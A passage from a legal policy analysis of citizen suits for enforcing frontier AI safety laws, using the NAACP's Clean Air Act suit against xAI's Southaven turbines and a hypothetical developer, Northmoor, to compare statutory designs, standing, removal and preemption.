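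The last step is that nobody controls the plaintiff. The President can dismiss an official who brings foolish cases, but he can't dismiss the Sacramento group. A citizen may also sue over a violation that officials have chosen not to pursue, and the department regards that choice as part of executive power. This is true, but a citizen plaintiff has much less power than an official. She cannot search a building or demand documents before she sues, and she has to ask a judge to impose any fine.

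### From Laidlaw to Tennessee

Justice Kennedy wrote in *Laidlaw* that public fines sought by private litigants raise "[d]ifficult and fundamental questions" under Article II, but he left them for another case because the parties had not argued them. In dissent, Justice Scalia thought it "constitutionally bizarre" that officials could lose the discretion to decide that nobody should sue over a violation, and he called the plaintiff "a self-appointed mini-EPA".

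Justice Ginsburg answered in a footnote that if the executive branch opposes a citizen suit, it can intervene and "bring the Government's views to the attention of the court". The Justice Department now quotes that footnote to support its position. The footnote better supports the view that the executive cannot end a citizen suit, because if it could, it would have little reason to intervene to give the court its views.

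The objection came up again in 2024, when the full Fifth Circuit left in place a $14.25 million penalty that environmental groups had won against ExxonMobil under the Clean Air Act. Judge Jones, dissenting with seven colleagues, warned that citizen suits could usurp the executive's role as prosecutor. Judge Davis, writing for himself and six others, saw no Article II problem because the Act limits what citizens can do, the United States supported that suit, and Congress wanted citizens to enforce the law. The second reason does not apply when the government opposes a suit, as the department pointed out in xAI's case.

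Defendants are now raising the issue elsewhere too. ABC News' *A pillar of environmental enforcement is targeted* (2026) describes a challenge by right-leaning legal activists and xAI to private groups' right to enforce several major laws. One of the activist groups, the libertarian law firm Pacific Legal Foundation, has raised the objection in a Tennessee court, in Tennessee Riverkeeper's latest Clean Water Act suit against a town. A ruling that Article II forbids private suits for public penalties would block such suits even when the government welcomed them. The Justice Department's main argument in Mississippi is narrower, because it would stop only suits the government objects to.

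### The turbines in Southaven

xAI trains and runs its Grok models partly at Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The power comes from gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines would need no air permits. It considered them "mobile", because each sat on a trailer, and "temporary", because each would stay for less than a year.

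The NAACP, a civil rights organization, disagreed. It sent its notice to xAI, EPA and the state on February 13, 2026, and sued 60 days later, on April 14, according to The Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (2026). According to the complaint, as summarized in Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026), xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech had at least 27 turbines on the site by April. The turbines had a capacity of at least 495 megawatts and could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. The NAACP asked for pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. At that rate, a single violation lasting a year could cost about $45 million, or 45 times SB 53's maximum penalty.

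On May 6, the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines. xAI moved to dismiss the case in June. It argued that the NAACP could not sue on behalf of its members and that the Clean Air Act gives states "primary responsibility" for air quality, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The company also claimed that the Act's citizen-suit provision "itself violates Article II", according to E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*.

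### The government asks to end the case

The Justice Department filed its own motion on June 15 to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it with prejudice, which would stop the NAACP from suing again over the same claims. *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, an analysis from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, says the United States had never before intervened in a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that the court must dismiss it.

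The statutory argument is that the government, as an intervening plaintiff, could drop the suit against xAI. The Clean Air Act lets the government intervene in a citizen suit "as a matter of right at any time", and an intervenor has the same status as an original party. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a plaintiff drop a case without the judge's permission if the defendant has not yet filed an answer or a motion for summary judgment, and xAI had filed neither.

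The last step is weak, because a plaintiff who drops a case ordinarily gives up only her own claims, not a co-plaintiff's. The department relied on *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023) to support it. Jesse Polansky, a doctor, had sued a company under the False Claims Act for allegedly helping hospitals overcharge Medicare. The government at first left the case to him. Years later it decided that the suit was not worth the burden, intervened and asked the judge to dismiss it. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that the government could do this over Polansky's objection.

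But Polansky sued over a fraud against the government, in the government's name, under a statute that expressly lets the government dismiss the action. The Clean Air Act has no such provision. The NAACP made this point in July, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. The department answered that a judge should read that power into the Act to avoid a constitutional problem. It added that the diligent-prosecution bar could not solve the problem, because the government would have to bring a case it didn't want in order to stop the NAACP's.

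To support its national-security claim, the department attached a statement from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He described Grok as one of only four advanced proprietary models able to support national security work, and one of three suitable for critical operations on classified networks. He said it had helped US forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the war with Iran, and that cutting the data center's power would impair that work. Mississippi's governor also opposed the suit.

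The department then argued that the judge was not entitled to consider any of this, because courts do not review decisions not to enforce. Under that theory, the government did not need the Pentagon's statement and could have ended the suit for a worse reason or for no reason.

Vladeck points out in *234. DOJ, Citizen Suits, and the xAI Litigation* that the department also did not argue that xAI was obeying the law. Vladeck is a legal scholar who sits on the board of Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, but the law professor Michael Gerrard made the same observation to Paddison (2026), in *Trump's Justice Department urges court to throw out pollution lawsuit*. Arguing that xAI was complying would have been awkward because EPA had written in a new rule in January that a turbine mounted on a trailer can "still be considered stationary".

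The motion also had a technical flaw. The Clean Air Act gives the right to intervene to the EPA Administrator, but the United States filed the motion. In July, the Justice Department said that Administrator Lee Zeldin also backed it. Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*, described this as correcting an apparent mistake.

### Judge Brown's two rulings

By September, Judge Debra Brown had not ruled on the motion. The government treated her silence as a refusal and appealed to the Fifth Circuit on September 18. The appeals court declined to pause the case, noting that she had not yet decided the question. Brown later held that the appeal was premature.

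On October 19, the judge let the EPA Administrator join the case but refused to let the government end it. She found no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act that gave the United States that power, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*, and she did not share the government's constitutional doubts. *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026) quotes her ruling that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments "may, for whatever reason, decline to enforce" the Act. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* adds that she did not consider the national-security concerns relevant.

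The Act determines whether the government can dismiss the suit, whatever the government's reasons. Those reasons may still matter when Brown decides whether to order xAI to switch off the turbines, because judges weigh the public interest before granting an injunction.

On October 30, Brown denied xAI's own motion in a 28-page opinion. She held that the NAACP had standing and that the turbines were not mobile sources. The state regulator had told xAI that they were, but its view did not bind the court.

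Brown also rejected the Article II objection. Citizen plaintiffs sue on their own behalf, in their own names, for penalties that redress harm to themselves, so "they are not exercising the federal government's executive power." Her reasoning is convincing as long as *Laidlaw* remains good law. If the Supreme Court accepted Scalia's view that a penalty paid to the Treasury does nothing for the plaintiff, she would lose one of her three reasons, and the other two concern whose name is on the complaint.

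xAI had a second constitutional argument, the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits Congress's power to hand government authority to private people. The best-known example is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* quotes Brown's conclusion that the citizen-suit provision does not violate this doctrine either. The two situations are not much alike. The coal producers could write rules for their competitors, whereas the NAACP asks a judge to apply a rule that Congress and the regulators wrote.

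*DOJ Says US Can Ax NAACP Suit Over X.AI Pollution* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that, days after the first ruling, the government was still telling Brown it could dismiss the suit. On November 30, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) reported that the government had asked her for permission to appeal. A party usually has to wait for a final judgment, so an early appeal normally needs the consent of both the trial judge and the appeals court. If the Fifth Circuit takes the case, the appeal will be before a court where eight judges have already expressed doubts about citizen suits.

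The turbines have kept running during the litigation. When Brown issued her second ruling, she had not yet decided the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, filed almost six months earlier. Lin reports that there were 69 turbines by October and that the regulator had let some of them stay five months beyond the original limit. So far, the dispute over who may sue has protected xAI about as well as a dismissal would have, though penalties for those months remain possible.

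### A state enforcing its own law

If California let citizens enforce SB 53, this would not affect the President's powers, because neither he nor his officers enforce California statutes. The US Attorney General would have no right to dismiss the Sacramento group's suit against Northmoor, even if Northmoor supplied the Pentagon.

A developer could try the same argument under the state's own constitution. California's requires the governor to "see that the law is faithfully executed", and New York's uses almost the same words as Article II. But the claim that all executive power belongs to one person fails in both states, because they divide that power by having voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor.

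In *California Business and Industrial Alliance v. Becerra* (2022), a California appeals court rejected a separation-of-powers challenge to the state's Private Attorneys General Act of 2004 (PAGA). PAGA lets an employee who has suffered a labor violation sue for penalties on the state's behalf, after giving a state agency notice and time to act. Most of the money goes to the state and the rest to the employees. A business association argued that PAGA took enforcement away from the executive without enough supervision. The court held that the California Supreme Court had already found PAGA consistent with the separation of powers, and it saw no meaningful difference between PAGA and other qui tam laws.

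The decision is good authority for a citizen suit under SB 53, but a PAGA plaintiff has suffered a violation herself and shares in the penalty. Neither would be true of the Sacramento group, so a developer could argue that the comparison with qui tam laws doesn't hold. Under California's test, the developer would still have to show that the law defeats or materially impairs another branch's core functions. That would be hard if the Attorney General received notice of every suit and could take over the enforcement by filing first.

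### Standing in California and New York

Article III of the US Constitution requires plaintiffs in federal court to show an injury, but this requirement does not apply to state courts. In *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989), Arizona taxpayers and a teachers' association had sued in state court over mineral leases on land meant to support schools. They won, and the mining companies holding the leases asked the US Supreme Court to reverse. The Court said the plaintiffs could not have started the case in federal court, but Arizona's courts were free to hear it, even though it depended on a federal statute.

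The companies could still appeal, because the judgment itself injured them. An AI developer would benefit from this rule. If the Sacramento group won in California's courts over Northmoor's missing summary, despite Northmoor's argument that SB 53 violated its right to free speech, Northmoor could ask the US Supreme Court to review the free speech question. The group would have to defend its victory there even if it had no federal standing.

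Each state decides who may sue. In California, the legislature and the voters largely make that choice. Until 2004, anyone could sue a business under the state's unfair competition law on behalf of the general public. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. Proposition 65 still lets any person sue over a missing warning about toxic chemicals.

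When a statute doesn't address standing, California judges often still require an injury. In *Limon v. Circle K Stores* (2022), a job applicant sued over the form a company used to get his consent to a background check. A federal court had dismissed the claim for lack of standing, and a state appeals court then did the same under California law because the faulty form had not harmed him. Northmoor would cite this case against anyone who complained only that a document was missing. A drafter can avoid this problem by writing that any person may sue, whether or not the violation has harmed them.

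**New York** is stricter by default. Its courts require plaintiffs to show an injury within the interests the statute protects. In *Society of Plastics Industry v. County of Suffolk* (1991), its highest court held that a trade group lacked standing because it had not shown harm different from the general public's. Few people could meet that test in a suit over catastrophic risk, which by definition threatens many people at once.

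New York's legislature has relaxed the rule before, in section 123-b of the State Finance Law, which lets a taxpayer sue a state official over illegal spending "whether or not such person is or may be affected or specially aggrieved". The legislature could add that phrase to the RAISE Act. But a suit against a private company differs from one over the state's own money, so a New York plaintiff should still plead any injury she has.

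### If the developer moves the case to federal court

A defendant that dislikes these state rules may try to move the case to federal court. Federal law allows this move, called removal, if the plaintiff could have filed the case there. A claim under a state AI law would normally qualify only if the parties came from different states and the dispute was worth more than $75,000.

The Sacramento group and Northmoor are both from California, so their case would stay in state court. If a New York group sued Northmoor under the RAISE Act, the parties would be from different states. Northmoor would still have to show that the amount in dispute was large enough for federal court, which might depend on whose claim it is. In *Urbino v. Orkin Services* (2013), the Ninth Circuit sent a PAGA case back to state court because the penalties mostly belonged to California, and a state is not a citizen of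 any state for this purpose. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, would not have to follow that ruling.

Suppose Northmoor does get the case into federal court and then argues that the group has no federal standing. If the group had chosen to sue there, the judge would dismiss the case. But when the defendant has removed the case, federal law requires the judge to send it back:

1. The group sues Northmoor in a New York court.
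2. Northmoor removes the case and says it belongs in federal court.
3. Northmoor or the judge notices that the group lacks the injury Article III requires.
4. The judge returns the case to the New York court, which applies New York's standing rules.

Northmoor can't end the case at step 3 by asking for dismissal. In *Collier v. SP Plus* (2018), an operator of airport parking garages removed a suit over its receipts to federal court, then promptly asked for dismissal on the ground that the customers had no federal standing. The Seventh Circuit sent the case back to state court and criticized the strategy as a waste of time. The party that removes a case has to prove that the federal court may hear it, so a developer that wants to stay in federal court must argue that the plaintiff has been injured. Judges can also order a defendant to pay the costs of an unreasonable removal.

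This can happen even after a trial. Wal-Mart removed a PAGA case to federal court and lost at trial. In *Magadia v. Wal-Mart Associates* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that the employee had no federal standing on one claim because the violation had not happened to him. It sent that claim back to state court, years after he had filed it there.

A developer with military customers may also be able to move a suit from state to federal court, because federal law allows removal of suits over acts a company performed under a federal officer's direction. If the Pentagon had told Northmoor to release its model without the outside test, Northmoor might qualify. Selling the Pentagon a finished model would probably not be enough, because no federal officer would have taken part in the decision to skip the test.

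### What a federal law would do to state suits

Congress could make most of these state rules irrelevant by preempting (overriding) the state laws, but it has not yet done so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for several years. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state statute, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless a court invalidates them or Congress preempts them.

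The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, could lead to a single federal law on frontier AI. Under that bill or any other, the availability of citizen suits depends on two clauses. The enforcement clause determines who may sue under the federal law, and the preemption clause determines what remains of state law. Small differences in the preemption clause can have large effects.

| Wording of the federal preemption clause | A California citizen suit under SB 53 |
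|---|---|
| Displaces all state laws on frontier model safety | Ends |
| Displaces state duties "different from, or in addition to" federal ones | Could continue where the two duties match |
| Sets a minimum and lets states be stricter | Continues |
| Silent | Continues unless SB 53 conflicts with the federal law |

The second row comes from medical-device law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that such wording does not stop a state from providing its own remedy for breach of a duty that matches the federal one. If both laws required a risk summary on the day of release, California could let citizens sue over its version even if the federal law left enforcement to officials, because the suits would add no new duty for the company.

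Citizens probably could not sue under state law over reports made to a federal agency. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court barred a state-law claim that a company had deceived the Food and Drug Administration, because policing fraud against a federal agency is that agency's job. If developers sent their incident reports to a federal office, a Californian who sued over a false or missing report would face the same objection.

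A federal law that displaced SB 53 and created its own citizen suit would be a poor trade for plaintiffs. They could bring a single case covering the whole country, but every plaintiff would need an injury that satisfies federal standing rules, which is hard to show when the violation is a missing document. Any defendant could also raise an Article II objection. A saving clause that preserved state suits would avoid both problems but would expose developers to several versions of the same duty.

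Congress could also reduce the constitutional risk by leaving out penalties and allowing citizens to seek only an order to comply, as the Clean Air Act did until 1990. The Justice Department objects mainly to citizens suing for money owed to the Treasury. In xAI's case, it also asked the judge to dismiss the request for an injunction, but only because it read the Act as giving it a right to dismiss the whole suit.

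### A power to dismiss, or a right to be heard

A legislature can settle the question in *NAACP v. xAI* by stating what officials may do when they oppose a citizen suit. The Clean Air Act lets them intervene, while the False Claims Act lets them dismiss the suit after the court has given the private plaintiff a hearing. In *Polansky*, the Supreme Court said that judges should grant the government's request to dismiss in all but the most exceptional cases, as long as the government reasonably explains why the suit's burdens outweigh its benefits.

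Suppose a federal law lets citizens sue Northmoor, and the Pentagon uses Northmoor's models. The Sacramento group sues on June 4, 2027, over the skipped biological test. On July 1, the Justice Department tells the court that the suit will delay an upgrade the military needs. If the department can only intervene, the judge hears that concern and may decline to restrict the model, but she can still decide whether Northmoor broke the law and impose a penalty. If the department can also seek dismissal, as it can under the False Claims Act, it could probably end the case in a few weeks, and no court would rule on the test.

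An express power to dismiss would make citizen suits easier to defend under the Constitution. The Fifth Circuit upheld qui tam suits in *Riley* partly because the government keeps so much control over them. National Law Review's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* observes that a win for the department in xAI's case would create an implied version of the False Claims Act's dismissal power, even without action by Congress. If Congress expects courts to recognize such a power, it would do better to write the power into the statute and attach conditions.

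The drawback is that officials would be most tempted to use the power when they do not want to act, which is when citizen suits are most needed. A frontier developer may also supply the government, so the official who decides whether to dismiss the suit may belong to an administration that depends on the defendant. In its statement about Grok, the Pentagon described this dependence and offered it as a reason to stop the suit.

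California's own False Claims Act takes a middle course. The state may seek to dismiss a private plaintiff's case only for good cause, and the plaintiff may oppose the request and present evidence. Good cause might include a real risk that the trial would reveal how to make a weapon even if the evidence were sealed. It should not include the developer's importance to the economy, since that would exempt every large frontier developer from the law.

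For a state AI law, a right to intervene is enough. Article II does not apply, *Becerra* suggests that California's constitution requires no veto, and the Attorney General can already block a suit by bringing a serious case first. A federal drafter has a harder choice, because a statute with no veto might lose its citizen suit altogether, while a veto written now would be available even if the courts never required one. A conditional clause could deal with this:

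> The Attorney General may intervene in any suit under this section. If the Supreme Court holds that the Constitution requires it, the Attorney General may also dismiss the suit for good cause, after stating the reasons publicly and giving the plaintiff a hearing.

The Justice Department would object even to this wording, because it argues that no court may review a decision not to enforce. But a judge would at least have a text to apply, and the government would have to state its reasons on the record before ending the case against Northmoor.

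## How the features change one another in a single statute

Congress and the courts developed the limits on environmental citizen suits piecemeal over several decades. If a legislature copied all of these limits into a frontier AI law, together they would have some effects that none has alone. The most serious is that a developer could ignore a disclosure duty until somebody noticed, then comply and pay nothing.

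### Free until the letter arrives

If a statute only requires notice before a suit, a developer gets a warning but still owes a penalty for the time it spent in violation. If the statute only bars suits over past violations, the developer can avoid the penalty by complying before a plaintiff files, but it doesn't know when that will be, so a careful developer complies early. If the statute has both rules, the developer learns that a suit is coming and the earliest day it can be filed. It can leave a risk summary unpublished until a notice letter arrives, then post the summary on the 59th day of a 60-day notice period.

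Raising the penalty does not solve this. A developer that always complies during the waiting period pays no penalty, whether the maximum is $1 million or $100 million and whether outsiders notice one breach in ten or nine in ten. A larger penalty only makes the developer more careful about meeting the deadline. Fee shifting doesn't help either if it depends on a suit, because the watchdog still has to pay for every letter, while the developer's only expense is writing a document it already owed.

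### Committed plaintiffs and easy cases

When penalties go to the treasury and the loser pays the winner's lawyers, the plaintiff's finances depend heavily on its chance of winning but not on the size of the penalty. A suit over Northmoor's missing summary takes about $36,000 of a lawyer's time, so if the Sacramento group has a 95 percent chance of winning, it can expect to lose $1,800 on average. A suit over the skipped biological test costs $987,500 in lawyers and experts, and at even odds the expected loss is $493,750. The skipped test is the more serious breach, but the group would find it far harder to pay for that case.

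The likely plaintiffs are therefore mission-driven groups funded by donors, and they will mostly bring cases they are almost sure to win. This makes suits for profit less of a concern, but it also means that citizens are unlikely to uncover skipped safety tests.

### A veto that needs no judge

Suppose a legislature adopted a wide bar, under which an investigation or a demand letter blocks a citizen suit. An attorney general who wanted to protect a developer would know from the required notice that a suit was coming, and a long waiting period would leave plenty of time to act. The attorney general could block any citizen suit in the state with almost no effort by opening an investigation on the 59th day of a 60-day wait.

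The ban on past-violation suits can make the block permanent. If the attorney general opens an investigation but does not pursue it, the developer can come into compliance before anyone shows that the investigation was a sham, leaving no present violation to sue over. An attorney general with a wide bar and a long wait could stop a suit without asking anyone, whereas the Justice Department had to ask a judge for the power to end the NAACP's suit against xAI.

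### Northmoor under three laws

All three laws below contain SB 53's six duties. The first two are federal and the third is a California amendment. In each, a government case blocks a citizen suit only if officials filed it in court first.

- **Clean Water Act copy:** Citizens wait 60 days and can sue only over a present violation. The maximum penalty is $68,445 a day, and only a plaintiff who prevails can recover fees.
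- **Clean Air Act wording:** Citizens wait 30 days and can sue over a present violation or a repeated past one. The daily penalty is the same, and the judge may award fees whenever that is appropriate.
- **State-court design:** Any person, harmed or not, can sue over any violation in the two years before the notice. The wait is 30 days for missing documents and 60 for everything else. A missing document costs up to $25,000 a day, or half that if the developer supplies it during the wait. A broken promise in the framework costs up to $1 million or the developer's gain, whichever is larger. The developer pays the lawyers and experts of a plaintiff who wins or whose suit brings compliance. If a letter alone brings compliance, it pays up to $15,000 for the letter.

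Northmoor behaves the same way each time. On March 1, 2027, it releases its model without the risk summary or the outside test. The group sends its notice on April 5. Northmoor posts the summary on May 20, 80 days after the release. The specialists finish the overdue test on May 28, and the company adopts a rule that no model may be released without their signed report. The group's members include a hospital security director who needed the summary, which should give the group standing in federal court.

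**Under the Clean Water Act copy**, Northmoor responds to the letter by posting the summary before June 4, which ends that violation. It has a strong argument that the testing violation ended on March 1, and the new rule makes a repeat unlikely. The group has nothing left to sue over. If its lawyer spent 20 hours on the letter at $600 an hour, the group owes her $12,000.

If Northmoor posted the summary on June 3, it would owe nothing for the delay. If the summary were still missing when the group sued on June 4, the maximum penalty would already be about $6.5 million for 95 days. Northmoor therefore has a strong reason to publish by June 3, but no comparable reason to publish on March 1.

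**Under the Clean Air Act wording**, the group sues on May 5, while the summary is still missing. Northmoor posts it on May 20, too late to stop the suit, and the maximum penalty for the 80 days is $5,475,600. The group leaves the skipped test out of its complaint because Northmoor has skipped only one. The shorter wait allows a claim that would have failed under the Clean Water Act copy, and it gives the Justice Department only 30 days to block that claim by suing first.

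With better advice, Northmoor would post the summary on May 4 and avoid the suit. But suppose it then releases another model on October 1, again without a summary, and posts one 20 days later after a second letter. The violation is now repeated, so the group can sue over both releases. The two delays total 84 days, so the maximum penalty is about $5.7 million. The repetition also helps the group establish federal standing, because two failures in two releases are fair evidence that a third will follow.

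Under the state-court design, the group sues on May 5 over the summary. The maximum penalty for that breach is $2 million, which is 80 days at $25,000 a day. On June 4 the group adds a claim over the skipped test, since running the test afterward does not erase the breach. If the early release brought in 2 percent of a month's revenue, the maximum penalty for skipping the test is $3.3 million.

California's Attorney General can still block a claim by suing over it first. If the office sues over the test on June 1, the group cannot bring that claim, but its case over the summary continues. To block both claims, the office would also have to sue over the summary by May 4.

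The table compares the results if Northmoor posts the summary on May 20 with the results if it hurries and posts it on May 4. In both cases, no official sues first.

| | Clean Water Act copy | Clean Air Act wording | State-court design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the suit survive if Northmoor posts on May 20? | No | Yes, over the summary | Yes, over the summary and the test |
| Does it survive if Northmoor posts on May 4? | No | No | Yes, over the summary and the test |
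| Who can stop it? | Northmoor, by complying before June 4; the Justice Department, by suing first | Northmoor, by complying before May 5; the Justice Department, by suing first | California's Attorney General, by suing first over the same duty |
| Greatest penalty, May 20 | $0 | $5,475,600 | $5.3 million |
| Greatest penalty, May 4 | $0 | $0 | $4.1 million |
| Who pays the group's lawyers? | The group | Northmoor if the group wins; the group if Northmoor posts on May 4 | Northmoor, if the group wins or brings compliance |

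Under either federal law, the Justice Department might also claim the power to dismiss the suit, which Judge Brown rejected in the xAI case.

The Clean Air Act wording has the highest figure in the table only because its daily rate is almost three times California's, and a developer that answers the letter quickly never pays it. Under the state-court design, Northmoor pays something however quickly it answers, but Congress could abolish that design more easily than the others. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption of state AI laws.

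Paying for successful letters creates a risk that someone will send them in bulk. The $15,000 limit per letter and the small number of large frontier developers would contain that risk. Even 20 successful letters a year would bring in at most $300,000 for all senders combined.

### The case for letting citizens sue

Supporters of citizen suits usually begin by arguing that they save public resources. *How Private Enforcement Exacerbates Climate Change* (Mance, 2023) summarizes and then criticizes this traditional view, which also holds that private suits guard against lax enforcement and regulators captured by industry, and encourage innovation and public participation. The argument about money is weaker for AI than for water, because thousands of factories discharge into rivers, while an official could check every large frontier developer's website in a day or two. Officials are more likely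 to need help with expensive cases over skipped tests, which are the cases citizens can least afford to bring.

Political reluctance is a better reason. In 2026, the federal government often bargained with AI companies. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, while the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* adds that nobody knows which agency is supposed to judge whether companies keep their commitments.

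The Cato Institute worries that officials have too much power over AI companies, which is a different problem from too little enforcement. A citizen suit would ease both, because the plaintiff must identify a published duty and persuade a judge that the developer broke it. Opponents can answer that a better agency would ease both too, and Ramzanali and Lenhart propose one. Opponents can also point out that officials are not always reluctant to act, since California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November.

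A federal citizen suit would face the same politics. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* notes that any AI bill could face a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. At the state level, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills moved toward transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over California's SB 1047.

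The last argument is that the threat of a suit makes companies comply, and some of the best evidence for it comes from opponents. Goldberg and Hansen, in their Progressive Policy Institute paper against private AI suits, report that California's Attorney General brought companies into compliance with the state's privacy law in 75 percent of the cases in which he sent a notice to correct a violation. They offer this as proof that public enforcement works. It also suggests that a notice works when a penalty can follow, though citizens' notices might carry less weight. The figure doesn't show how many companies had waited for a notice before complying, which is the behavior that the AI statute copied from the Clean Water Act would reward.

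The threat of a suit is weaker still when outsiders cannot see the breach. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, which OpenAI did not report and which came to light only later. The institute thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report it. A citizen would have faced the same uncertainty, and would probably have learned of the incident long after it was over. Of the three designs, only the state-court one would clearly allow a suit over a single late report of that kind.

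### The Purple Line

Mance objects that private plaintiffs can use a law against its own purpose. Her main example is the Purple Line, a light-rail project in the Maryland suburbs of Washington. Planners expected it to reduce traffic and greenhouse gas emissions, at an initial cost of $1.93 billion. Residents of Chevy Chase, a wealthy town on the route, did not want it, and in 2014 a nonprofit made up of residents sued, claiming among other things that the line would destroy the habitat of a tiny transparent crustacean. A judge stopped the project while scientists investigated, and they found no evidence that the animal lived there. The nonprofit sued twice more. When Mance wrote, the line was still under construction, years late and nearly $4 billion over its original cost.

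A suit of that kind differs from a citizen suit against a polluter. The residents relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their decisions. Mance acknowledges in a footnote that the act has no citizen-suit clause and that plaintiffs enforce it through a general statute on challenging agencies. They sue the government to hold up a project, so any delay is a success for them. The Sacramento group would sue a company, Northmoor, for breaking a rule, and Northmoor could end most of the dispute by complying. Mance also credits the environmental laws of the 1970s with great success against the pollution they targeted.

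Her warning still applies to court orders. A group that opposes AI in general, or a rival developer acting through a friendly nonprofit, might sue over a missing paragraph to keep a model off the market. If the model helps hospitals find flaws in their software, the delay could make people less safe. A legislature could prevent much of this by letting judges order a developer to publish the document or run the test, but to withdraw the model only if the plaintiff proves a serious danger. It could also bar competitors from suing and require plaintiffs to tell the judge who is paying for the case.

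A statute cannot make private plaintiffs share the public's priorities, however it is drafted. If every well-funded group cares only about biological weapons, developers will face suits over those and none over cyberattacks, and they may move safety staff from cyberattacks to biology. The Attorney General can correct that only by suing over cyberattacks.

### Prosecutors and private lawyers

Goldberg and Hansen argue that enforcing AI laws takes a prosecutor's judgment. When an AI system causes harm, an investigator must find out whether the developer, the business that deployed the system or the user was at fault, then decide whether a fine would do any good. They write that private lawyers "sue first and ask questions later". Goldberg is the managing partner of a law firm's Washington office. The paper mainly concerns systems that help decide who gets a job, insurance or medical care.

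For most of SB 53's duties, there is little question of who was at fault, because only the developer can publish its own risk summary. The notice rule also requires citizens to notify the developer and the state of the complaint before suing. Goldberg and Hansen would go further and allow penalties only when someone used AI maliciously and caused specific, identifiable harm, which would leave SB 53 without penalties until after a catastrophe.

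The example of Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act is harder to dismiss. The act requires companies to make certain disclosures before they collect fingerprints or similar data, and people can claim $1,000 per violation. In 2019, the state's supreme court held that people could sue without having suffered any harm. Plaintiffs filed 9 cases in the year before the ruling, 134 in the year after it, and more than 200 in the year after that. The restaurant chain White Castle faced potential liability of $17 billion because 9,500 employees had scanned their fingerprints at work every day. In a study of class actions under the act, the average plaintiff received $506 and the lawyers received $11.5 million.

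Paying penalties to the treasury removes the payouts that motivated those cases. Goldberg and Hansen assume that private lawyers would keep the penalties under an AI law, but they wouldn't under any of the three designs. A missing summary also counts as one violation per release, however many people use the model, so total liability cannot multiply as it did against White Castle. Lawyers would still be motivated by their fees, though fee limits and settlement review can restrain this.

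Goldberg and Hansen are right that defendants lose the protection of the federal injury requirement in state court. The state-court design removes that protection on purpose. A cautious legislature could try the design for a few years first. Vermont's legislature did something similar in 2024 when it passed a privacy bill with a right to sue that would have begun in 2027 and expired in 2029. The right to sue covered only data brokers and companies that handled the data of at least 100,000 residents, but the governor still vetoed the bill, partly because of that right.

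### Judging a risk without revealing it

Few people outside the companies can judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI labs disclose too little about their safety measures and tests for anyone to verify their claims. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a private market for independent assurance does not yet exist, so the government must do that work first. A judge choosing between two experts would have few settled standards to apply.

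The objection is weaker when the dispute is only about whether something happened. A court can see without an expert that a summary is missing, or find from Northmoor's calendar and invoices that the specialists never came, but it needs an expert to decide whether a framework is adequate or whether a different test was just as good. A legislature could therefore let citizens sue over missing documents and skipped steps, and leave the adequacy of a framework to officials or licensed reviewers.

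The FRONTIER Act would license independent organizations to assess whether a very large developer's framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the developer followed it, according to King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. Ball (2025) also proposes private certifiers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, but the scheme would be voluntary and would offer developers protection from liability when customers misuse their models. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. If a citizen could cite an auditor's finding that a developer had skipped a test, she would not have to prove it from outside the company.

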